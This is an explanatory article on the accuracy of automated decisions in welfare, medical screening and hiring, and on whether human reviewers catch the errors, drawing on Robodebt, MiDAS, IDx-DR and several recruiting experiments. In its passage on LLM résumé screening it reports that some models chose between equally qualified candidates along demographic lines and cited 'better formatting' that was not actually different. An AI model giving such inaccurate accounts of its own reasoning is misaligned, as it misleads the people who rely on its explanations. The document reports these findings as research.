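According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028 for payment, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

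### Would more reliable software have helped?

When an employer didn't break down a claimant's pay by week, MiDAS divided the quarter's earnings equally among its 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with fortnights. Both systems, like the program that ranked applicants by surname, could apply a faulty rule with perfect consistency. Doing this division correctly every time would have produced the same false accusations.

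Figures from Michigan give a rough idea of how much the rule mattered. By May 2017, reviewers had checked 14,454 of the cases in which staff had some involvement and had reversed 6,872 of them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of those reversals to wage averaging, which the US Department of Labor had disallowed. Only about 13% of the cases checked were reversed for other reasons. However, reviewers reversed findings based on wage averaging whenever an employer failed to supply weekly wages, so some of the claimants may have worked in the weeks in question.

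Having a person in the process didn't prevent these errors. Michigan's staff could make the fraud decision themselves, but they used the same decision trees as the software. In the formula for residual error, a person who follows the machine's rule has a *d* of zero for every error that the rule causes. Cases that went to an investigator had a lower reversal rate (44%, against 85%), but this may not mean that people helped, because the two groups of cases probably differed from the start. If the cases decided by computer included more people who hadn't replied, the reviewers' policy of overturning those findings would explain some of the gap.

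Income averaging would have done less damage if it had only flagged records for review, since a mismatch between averaged and reported income is a reasonable cause to look more closely. In Australia, many people responded with payslips or bank statements, and the government worked out what they owed from those. About 202,000 members of the class action had no debt based on averaging, and the judge in 2021 thought their claims were weak. In the four-stage model, averaging was tolerable for analysing information but indefensible for selecting a decision. Even as a flag it was a burden, since each false alarm sent somebody searching for old payslips.

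The rule and its automation were both to blame. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. An official working through the student's case by hand might have asked when the student stopped working. Automation also made it easy to apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone had established whether it was lawful.

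### Autonomy after a trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and this damage is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Screening prevents most of the vision loss, but eye specialists are scarce and many patients never see one. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis on its own.

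The evidence comes from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, in which Abràmoff and colleagues studied 900 people at primary care clinics who had diabetes but no history of diabetic retinopathy. Clinic staff took the retinal photographs for the AI after standardised training, as they would in ordinary use. Certified photographers also took more detailed images, which an independent reading centre graded. The researchers then compared the AI's results with those grades. A positive case meant more than mild retinopathy, or swelling in the central retina, in at least one eye.

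| | Threshold set in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom it detected) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom it cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system could also grade the images of 96.1% of participants. Both results exceeded their thresholds, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. Only 198 participants had the disease, too few to rule out a true sensitivity as low as 83%.

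These figures are close to the two 90% rates of the employer's imaginary screening software. Of 1,000 patients like those in the trial, with usable images, about 238 would have the disease. The system would detect 208 of them and miss 30, and it would raise 71 false alarms among the rest. About 4% of the people it cleared would therefore have the disease, a higher error rate than among the employer's rejections. The FDA authorised the system to work without human oversight even though its accuracy was not near-perfect.

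The follow-up after each result makes the test's errors easier to accept. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* explains that a patient who tests positive needs care from an eye specialist, while one with little or no disease should be tested again in 12 months. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one unnecessary appointment. A missed case is more serious because the patient goes home reassured, but the retest may still find the disease. For a patient who would otherwise have had no eye examination, a test that finds seven out of eight cases is a large improvement.

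The authorisation is also limited to adults with diabetes and a specific set of findings, and the system works only with particular cameras. When the maker, Digital Diagnostics, developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina, it funded a new study at eight primary care sites, with FDA input on the endpoints and statistics. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the researchers registered their plan in advance, but the dates in the paper show that they did so 26 days after enrolment began.

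The maker accepts contractual liability for the diagnosis, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls innovative but exceptional. The company therefore has a reason to care about errors that affect patients, unlike the Michigan agency, which collected penalties from the people it accused.

The review also cites the manufacturer's report that the system is in use at more than 1,000 clinics. Most other results from practice are about access and efficiency. The 2026 paper *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. In the trial in specialist clinics, autonomous screening increased the clinics' productivity. None of these results is an error rate. The closest figure comes from an evaluation of another system, EyeArt,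 which detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 consecutive screenings from England's national programme.

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a newer system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

Once a clinic adopts such a system, nobody examines the patients the system clears until their next test, so missed cases go unnoticed, much like an employer's false rejections. According to the 2026 paper, removing the clinician from the process also removes a continual feedback signal. Clinics could recover some of that feedback by sending a random sample of cleared patients to a specialist.

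### What appeals can and can't reveal

In Michigan and Australia, appeals revealed the problem long before the authorities fixed it. Michigan's backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The state's auditor found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest.

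Appeals are a skewed sample because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. Judges also upheld few of the agency's other decisions on appeal, only 21%. Appeals settled 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases, about 7% of the total, and a later review of the rest reversed 70% of them. The appeals therefore probably exaggerated the error rate somewhat, but they were still a valid warning that it was high.

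A random check would have been quicker and more accurate. A small sample is enough to show that a system usually fails, although showing that it almost never fails takes thousands of cases. If an official had picked 20 of the computer's fraud findings at random and investigated them, about 17 would have turned out to be wrong. The official would have had to call the claimants and employers, because running the cases through the same decision trees again would have produced the same findings.

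In Australia, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on those rulings, and the government kept using averaging against other people. Each appeal corrects one decision, and a faulty rule can produce new errors much faster than a tribunal can hear cases.

Among its 57 recommendations, the Robodebt Royal Commission called for agencies to tell people in plain language when a decision is automated, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also called for a body to audit automated decisions, a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, and a pause in debt collection while a person disputes the debt. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*,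 thinks the reforms that followed protect individual rights better and show some promise, still untested, against systemic harm, but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such schemes.

In July 2026, Australia was still working on general rules for automated decisions, and iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* described a newer dispute over aged-care funding. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has decided each older person's level of funding from information that assessors collect. Many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support, and the assessors could not override the result. The upper house of parliament has passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, is investigating.

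The health department had received 834 requests for internal review. That number alone is a poor measure of how often the tool is wrong, because some people who asked for a review may have received the correct level of funding, others may not have known they could ask, and people given too much funding have no reason to complain.

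## How accurate are automated hiring tools?

People seldom find out that hiring software wrongly rejected them, so appeals are even less useful for judging its accuracy than they were for benefits decisions. Most of the evidence comes from tests on invented résumés and one large experiment on real applicants.

An application may pass through a parser, a ranking model, an AI voice interviewer and an automatic rejection rule before anybody answers it. Qualified applicants have to pass every step, so modest losses add up, and a vendor that tests only its own step won't measure the total. If the parser garbles 2% of qualified applicants' records badly enough to eliminate them, and the ranking and the interview each eliminate 10% of those who remain, the process loses about 21% of qualified applicants.

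*Fairness Is Not Enough* describes an outside audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that predict people's personalities. The products' results changed substantially with irrelevant details of the upload, such as the résumé's file format.

### Why is accuracy in hiring hard to measure?

The obvious way to test a screening method is to check a year later whether the high scorers do the job better. Psychologists measure this by the correlation between scores and job performance, which they call the method's validity. A validity of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means perfect prediction.

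Employers can see how well people perform only if they hire them, and they mostly hire high scorers. Any hiring method looks weaker when it is tested only on good and very good applicants, a problem known as range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that hiring the top half of applicants by score shrinks the spread of scores by 40%.

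Measures of job performance are noisy too. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues put the average reliability of these measures at .60, where 1 would mean no measurement error, and cite a figure of .46 for managers. At .60, even a method that predicted true performance perfectly would correlate only .77 with measured performance. Noisy measures and data limited to the people hired can together halve a method's observed validity. For example, a method with a true validity of .42 would show a validity of about .20 in the records of an employer that hired the top half of applicants by score.

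Researchers correct for both problems, but the corrections can also be wrong. About 80% of validity studies test current employees who were hired by some other method, so range restriction is usually slight. Earlier reviews applied large corrections to these studies anyway, and so overestimated the validity of many methods. Partly for this reason, the estimate for unstructured interviews has fallen from .38 to .19.

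Checking software against past hiring decisions is quicker, but software can score well by repeating old biases. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of its own résumé data. The tool learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon eventually abandoned it.

Recruiters also disagree with each other, so agreement with one recruiter is limited evidence that a tool is accurate. Suppose two recruiters each judge 90% of applications correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on only 82% of applications. Software that agrees with one of them 82% of the time could therefore be as accurate as the other. If it agrees 95% of the time, it must repeat at least half of that recruiter's mistakes. Before treating either recruiter's judgments as correct, an employer could give both the same hundred applications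 and measure how often they agree.

### How well do people choose?

Sackett and colleagues collected validity estimates for many established selection methods. Structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same job-related questions, came out on top at .42. To show what such numbers mean, the last column below applies them to the employer with 1,000 applicants, 200 of them qualified, and a shortlist of 260:

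| How the employer chooses | Validity | Qualified people on the shortlist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0 | 52 |
| Years of experience | .07 | 58 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | 70 |
| Cognitive ability test | .31 | 83 |
| Structured interview | .42 | 95 |
| Six methods combined | .61 | 119 |

The counts assume that scores and performance follow a bell curve and that "qualified" means the best fifth of applicants. Under those assumptions, a structured interview rejects more than half of the qualified applicants. It gets 73% of its decisions right, compared with 80% for rejecting everyone, but it is far more useful.

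A tool would need a validity above .9, more than twice that of a structured interview, to shortlist 180 qualified people as the employer's hypothetical software did. So a vendor that advertises 90% accuracy is almost certainly measuring something easier to achieve than predicting who will do the job well, such as agreement with recruiters.

Validity also varies widely around these averages. The validity of structured interviews ranges from .18 to .66, excluding the top and bottom tenth of settings. For unstructured interviews, the low end of that range is slightly below zero, so in some workplaces they are no better than choosing at random. The cognitive test may be weaker than the table suggests, since a review of studies from this century estimated its validity at .23.

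Sackett and colleagues covered only established methods, and wrote in 2023 that they were eager to see comparable evidence on newer ones, such as recorded video interviews and automated essay scoring. Until a tool has been studied this way, we can only guess how valid it is.

### Can language models recognise the stronger résumé?

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* compensates for the missing performance data by constructing pairs of résumés in which the better candidate is known. Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from Greenhouse, a recruitment site, and had language models write a résumé for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. They also made equally qualified pairs by rewording a résumé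 without changing its qualifications. Nine models compared the résumés two at a time and could decline to choose.

Ranges in the table cover résumés written by two models, Claude and Gemini. The last column is for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Right when one qualification apart | Right when three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
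| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was right 96% of the time, averaged over all the unequal pairs, and no other model did better than 95%. Small differences between applicants matter most, because Castleman and colleagues expect many applicants for a competitive job to be about that close.

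Most mistakes were abstentions, where the model failed to choose a candidate. These made up 93% of the median model's errors on unequal pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the weaker candidate in about 3 pairs per 1,000, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in nearly one in five. The larger Llama model looks the worst in the first column mostly because it abstained too readily, which also explains why it did so well on equal pairs. If a recruiter handles the ties, a model like that wastes the recruiter's time but rarely harms an applicant. However, many real systems have to rank candidates, so they need some way to break ties.

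Models abstained less reliably when the résumés of two equally qualified candidates hinted at their race or gender. Most models then picked one candidate more than 10% of the time. Some of their explanations described the qualifications as equal but cited "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same.

When Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with real, anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum, the share of correct choices also fell, by an average of 9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 still chose correctly 92% of the time.

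All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer and larger models generally did better, so the leading models of late 2026 probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the test only measures whether a model recognizes that one candidate has everything the other has and more. Castleman and colleagues call success on it necessary but not sufficient, and the 96% can't be compared with the .42 for structured interviews. A model could read every résumé perfectly and still predict performance badly, because much of what a résumé contains is a weak predictor. Years of experience, for example, are among the easiest details to read but have a validity of .07.

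### Which groups do the tools favour?

The best-known evidence of racial bias in AI résumé screening comes from an experiment that Wilson and Caliskan published in 2024 and describe in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025). They put 80 different names on 554 résumés and compared these with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. Three language models converted each text into a list of numbers, and the résumés whose numbers were closest to the job description's ranked highest.

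In the top 10% of the rankings, white-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names never did better than white men's. Each percentage is a share of tests, and a small but statistically significant gap counts as much as a large one, so the figures don't mean that a white applicant's chances were ten times as good.

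Castleman and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, they chose white men least often. They favored women over men more often than not, and Black candidates over white ones, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites an experiment that fits neither pattern, in which several leading models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Its own audit of eight AI platforms found biases that varied with the role and the combination of race and gender. Some models gave lower scores to candidates who included any demographic signal.

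Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Wilson and Caliskan used models that measured the similarity of texts, while Castleman and colleagues used chat models that developers had trained to behave acceptably. Castleman and colleagues suspect that this training overcorrected. Wilson and Caliskan also varied only the names, whereas some of the later résumés mentioned things like an award from an association for a particular demographic group. Forcing a choice between equally qualified candidates also magnifies a slight preference, because nothing else separates them. When one candidate was better qualified, the models' errors favoured the groups at similar rates.

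A name can also affect individual applicants without putting any group at a disadvantage. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short résumé summaries, changing only the applicant's name. The sentences about what the person had done changed little, but the sentence about how well they suited the job varied more, mainly in a small number of extreme cases. In a simulation, this variation made hiring decisions less stable. If changing the name reversed the decision for 40 of every 1,000 applicants, but each group gained as often as it lost, an audit comparing the groups' selection rates would not detect the reversals.

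Evidence from tools in use is scarcer. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites a study of about 400,000 candidates whom 26 employers assessed on one commercial platform. The platform builds fairness constraints into its models. Black candidates passed at 93% of the rate for white candidates, Hispanic candidates at 97% of the rate for white candidates, and women at 98% of the rate for men. If 50% of white candidates passed, then 46.5% of Black candidates did. The researchers have ties to the platform.

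So it makes little sense to ask whether AI screening in general favours or disfavours white men. An employer has to test its chosen model on the jobs it is filling.

### Letting AI do the interview

Most tests of résumé screeners don't lead to anyone being hired, but *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment that did. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, on applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) puts the total at 70,884 applications for 48 openings. After an initial screen, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a recruiter, to be interviewed by the firm's AI voice agent, or to choose between the two.

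Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Of the four stages, the experiment automated information acquisition but not decision-making. Similarly, a 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper treats AI agents as "information-collection technologies".

Professional recruiters had forecast that the AI would do worse. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes, reports these effects of AI interviews, counted over all applicants:

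| Outcome | Change compared with human interviews |
| --- | --- |
| Job offers | 12% more |
| People starting the job | 18% more |
| People still there after 30 days | 17% more |

New hires were about as likely to last a month after an AI interview as after a human one, since the number who started and the number who stayed rose by almost the same percentage with AI interviews. If the AI interviews had led to more offers simply by making everyone look better, a larger share of the new hires should have quit or failed. The results instead suggest that recruiters had been turning away suitable people after human interviews, and that the AI interviews gave them better grounds for making offers.

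Staying for 30 days is a crude measure of performance, though, because a call centre may keep mediocre workers for longer than that. The result also may not apply to jobs where the interview has to explore unusual experience. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from them. Applicants found the AI less natural, but nearly four in five of those who had a choice picked it.

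The experiment is good evidence for letting software conduct this kind of interview, but the software never decided who got the job, so the experiment provides no evidence for letting software make that decision.

### When many employers share a tool

An employer that rejects 20 of 200 qualified applicants does limited harm if the 20 can get a similar job elsewhere. Whether they can depends on what the other employers use. Suppose the same 200 people apply to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of them:

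| | Five employers with independent errors | Five employers with the same software and settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong rejections in total | About 100 | 100 |
| People whom nobody wrongly rejects | About 118 | 180 |
| People whom all five reject | Almost certainly none | 20 |

Each employer's error rate is 10% in both columns, so no employer would see a difference. But the 20 people would face a single disappointment in one case and have no way into the occupation in the other. Real markets fall between the two columns because employers set different criteria and attract different applicants.

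US medical residencies, the hospital jobs in which new doctors train, come fairly close to a shared system. Applicants apply to many programs through one national service, ERAS. In July 2025, the AAMC, the association of medical colleges that runs ERAS, began giving every program free access to Cortex, Thalamus's tool for reviewing applications.

Cortex reads grades for clinical placements from medical schools' transcripts and shows how they compare with other students' grades. This is useful because the schools use more than 40 grading scales, and some give honours to 5% of students while others give them to nearly everyone.

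In autumn 2025, users noticed that some of the grades shown in Thalamus' Cortex were wrong. Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) attributes the errors to text-recognition software that misread poor or badly aligned scans. The official transcripts were intact, and reviewers could open them in Cortex. According to Thalamus' *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), programs could not use the extracted grades to filter, sort or automatically reject applicants.

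These parsing errors occurred before any judgement about the applicant, so every program that looked at the grade would have seen the same mistake. By mid-October, about 10% of programs had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants. If an applicant with a misread grade had applied to 50 programs, perhaps five would have seen the wrong grade.

Thalamus says there is no current evidence that the errors affected anyone's interviews. It had received only 10 reports of inaccurate grades among more than 4,000 customer inquiries, and in every case the reviewers had identified the correct grade from the original documents. But those reports can't include any errors that reviewers missed. Applicants couldn't check for errors themselves, because they couldn't see how Cortex displayed their grades. Thalamus promised them a portal to view the displayed grades in the following season.

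After fixes, the company put accuracy above 99.3%. At that rate, an applicant with seven extracted grades would have up to a 5% chance of at least one mistake if errors were independent. But a bad scan probably spoils several grades at once, so the errors would be concentrated among fewer applicants.

As part of the fix, Thalamus ran the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models and compared the answers, though related models may well make the same mistakes. It also began extracting grades from a separate evaluation that each medical school writes, which should be a better check because a bad scan of one document needn't affect the other. Thalamus is discussing having schools send the grades as data, so that software would not have to read them from documents.

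## Does human review correct automated hiring errors?

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. At the others, a recruiter is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

How well human review works depends on the two rates in the formula for residual error: the share of the software's errors that the recruiter corrects (*d*) and the share of its correct decisions that the recruiter overturns (*f*). Researchers can't measure either rate from ordinary hiring records, so they use invented candidates or real people whose abilities have already been measured.

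### How many errors do reviewers catch?

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources staff. Each participant read 16 résumés for a job as head of quality management at a car company and decided which applicants met a list of criteria. Half did. Some participants also saw advice, supposedly from a prescreening, that was right 75% of the time.

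| | Correct decisions, across the five experiments |
| --- | --- |
| People without advice | 68–73% |
| People with AI advice, overall | 67–74% |
| After correct advice | 71–78% |
| After wrong advice | 56–63% |
| The advice by itself | 75% |

In these experiments, *d* was 56–63% and *f* was 22–29%. By the earlier break-even formula, reviewers with those rates reduce errors only if the software is wrong more than about 26–34% of the time. The AI advice was wrong 25% of the time, and in every experiment people who had the advice did slightly worse than the advice alone.

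Wrong advice also led people to make errors they would have avoided on their own, lowering their accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points compared with people who had no advice. Those who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as those who followed correct advice, so they apparently did not notice it was wrong. Human resources staff did no better than students. Explaining the advice did not help much either, whether by highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's output or by charting how well the applicant met each criterion.

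If a recruiter with *d* at 62% and *f* at 23% reviewed all 1,000 of the employer's applications, the software's 100 errors would become about 245. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since people overrule software less often when they know it is usually right, though they may then also check it less.

### Can a better AI make recruiters worse?

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) argues that human review can correct automated hiring errors. In the paper's model, a recruiter can either accept the AI's answer or make an effort, which always finds the right answer. The recruiter prefers to avoid effort, and so makes it only when the AI's answer is doubtful enough.

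Suppose a recruiter finds it worthwhile to review an application closely only if the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If a mediocre AI gives an applicant an 80% chance of being good enough, the recruiter looks closely and gets the right answer. If a better AI gives the same applicant a 95% chance, the recruiter accepts that estimate without looking closely and is wrong 5% of the time, so the better AI leads to worse decisions. With an AI that is always right, the recruiter makes no effort and no mistakes. Accuracy in the model therefore falls and then rises as the AI improves.

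To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so their mathematical ability was known. The recruiters had to pick those above a certain level in mathematics, ignoring everything else, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They worked with no AI or with one of three AIs, and their instructions stated how accurate it was. The first 12 résumés were for practice, with feedback after each decision. These are the results for the other 32:

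| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly put in more effort, spending about ten seconds longer on each résumé, though they didn't click on significantly more of its sections. The effect on accuracy was much weaker. The one-point gap between recruiters using the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On Dell'Acqua's ten-point measure, which gave credit for being confident and right, the gap was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Recruiters with the good AI did about two points better than those with none, although some retellings claim they did worse. That difference wasn't significant either.

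Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, thinks that the more important comparison is with the AI by itself. The 85% AI working alone would have beaten every group of recruiters who had an imperfect AI. The paper's numbers support this. (At one point Collins writes that the recruiters with the *weaker* AI would have reached 85% by doing nothing. They would have reached 75%.)

These figures imply that, of every 100 recommendations from the 85% AI, the recruiters overruled about 8 of the 15 wrong ones and about 18 of the 85 right ones, which roughly accounts for the 11 points they lost. The same calculation for the 75% AI implies that they corrected 24 of its 25 errors. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so these counts are only rough estimates.

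Too little trust in the AI did a lot of harm in the experiment. The model rules this out because it assumes that effort always produces the right answer. Recruiters with the perfect AI knew that it had been right more than 99% of the time but still overruled 15% of its recommendations. The perfect AI raised the accuracy of experienced recruiters by only 11 points, compared with 17 for the less experienced.

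Collins also doubts that the accuracy gap would reappear if the experiment were repeated. The instructions described one imperfect AI as making "a few mistakes" and the other as making "some mistakes", so it is unclear whether recruiters reacted to the percentages or to the wording.

Collins would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right here, where someone had already measured the AI's accuracy, and the recruiters had no information that the AI lacked and little reason to look for any. But an employer that doesn't know whether its software is 85% or 65% accurate can't tell whether its recruiters should defer to it.

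### Do reviewers correct bias?

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people counteract an AI that favours one race. Their 528 participants were US adults from an online panel, not selected for experience in hiring. In each of four rounds, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so a participant who noticed this had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

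The first round had no AI. The others had simulated recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was about as strong as the researchers had measured in real language models, though for some participants they reversed its direction. The severely biased AI recommended everybody from one group and nobody from the other. The results cover 1,526 rounds and 16 occupations:

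| AI recommendations | Chose more white men, high-status jobs | Chose more white men, low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white men | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour white men | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were about as biased as its recommendations. The AI favoured white men for high-status jobs 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Even when the AI was severely biased, participants went against its recommendations in only about one round in ten for high-status jobs and one in seven for low-status jobs. Participants who described the recommendations as poor were still influenced by them in some conditions.

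Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task common in workplace bias training that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first made people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, such as Black men for high-status jobs. The evidence is thin because, although the overall pattern was statistically significant, none of the individual comparisons was. The analysis didn't find that the test changed how people responded to a biased AI.

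The experiment probably exaggerates how easily an AI can mislead a recruiter. Participants had four equally good candidates and a minute for each, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and no single choice among them was a mistake. But the results may also make the reviewers look better than they were, because the researchers dropped the 15% of original rounds in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended.

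A moderate bias is also nearly impossible to see in one shortlist. A shortlist of two white men and one Black man is unremarkable, and only the totals over many vacancies would reveal a pattern. Employers therefore can't rely on individual recruiters to notice bias in the shortlists they review.

Professional recruiters did better in Denmark. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs and contact suitable people. Since 2023 the system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. It hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. The table compares the share of available women whom recruiters contacted with the share of men, so 1 means equal rates:

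| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| The AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who used the list, in total | 0.85 |
| – their choices from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they then found themselves | 0.88 |

Here the combination was better than either alone, at least for gender balance. The recruiters corrected part of the AI's imbalance when they chose from its list, but the result was still less balanced than that of an ordinary search. The rest of the improvement came from searching again afterwards, which a recruiter who only reviews the software's shortlist can't do.

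The comparison wasn't randomised. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, based partly on how difficult the job seemed, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start. The ratios also include everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job, and Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired. Kaya and Bogers did find that more balanced lists drew no fewer positive replies from candidates.

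Combining people with AI achieved much less in the accuracy experiments. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI did 0.4 points better than that AI alone, effectively a tie, and every other group that received AI advice did worse than the AI would have alone.

### Do recruiters know how much they are delegating?

In the experiments, people could easily tell which part was the AI's recommendation. This can be harder at work. Surati, Bellini and Black (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. Nearly all felt they made the decisions themselves, but many had AI write the job description, the interview questions and the scoring criteria, and then summarise what each candidate said.

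One recruiter felt in control while "almost blindly" advancing the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved. Another gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. A team elsewhere used AI-written scoring criteria without noticing that one criterion covered something they had never asked the candidates about.

A reviewer who uses the AI's criteria to check its ranking will tend to agree with it, as Michigan's fraud investigators did when they used the same decision trees as the software. Several recruiters worried about losing skills, and one junior recruiter was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it.

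Surati and colleagues studied only 22 volunteers, so their results can't show how common this is, and they didn't measure whether the recruiters' decisions got worse. Still, recruiters will probably say they are in control if their employer asks.

### What would make review work better?

In a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues' oversight framework, an AI transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability. A hiring manager checks individual cases and may ignore the score, a technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair. The technician and the compliance officers can stop the scoring altogether.

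The manager also gets a warning when the sound is poor or the transcript contains many errors, which is more likely for applicants whose first language isn't English. This seems a good idea because it directs attention to the scores most likely to be wrong. Writing down everyone's role also showed that two official overseers may each leave a problem to the other. The manager is also expected to finish quickly, which gives them a reason not to check closely.

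The example is a design, and nobody has measured how many errors it would catch. The evidence for other common proposals is uneven:

| Proposal | Evidence from these hiring studies |
| --- | --- |
| More time per case | A different time limit made little difference in one pair of experiments |
| Access to the original application | Reviewers had it in the résumé experiments and still followed wrong advice |
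| Judging before seeing the score | Recommended, but not tested |
| Planted test cases | Not tested as a safeguard |
| Sampling rejected applicants | Not tested |
| Authority to overrule | Necessary for any correction, but recruiters often use it badly |

Giving recruiters more time and access to the résumé is still worthwhile. A recruiter who sees only a score cannot correct it. At Jobindex, the candidates recruiters contacted were more balanced by gender than those they only viewed, possibly because the recruiters had thought harder about the candidates they contacted.

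Surati and colleagues suggest that recruiters explain their own reasoning before they see anything from the AI. This may help, because Cecil and colleagues found that people without advice did better than people with wrong advice. Suppose a recruiter who is right 73% of the time judges all 1,000 applications first, and the employer then compares those judgements with those of its 90% accurate software. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 316 applications, including 73 of the software's 100 errors. A second person could then concentrate on those 316. The recruiter should record each judgement before seeing the software's, because advice can change people's minds even after they have decided. The recruiter still has to read every application, though, and a recruiter and software that rely on the same résumé will often make the same mistake.

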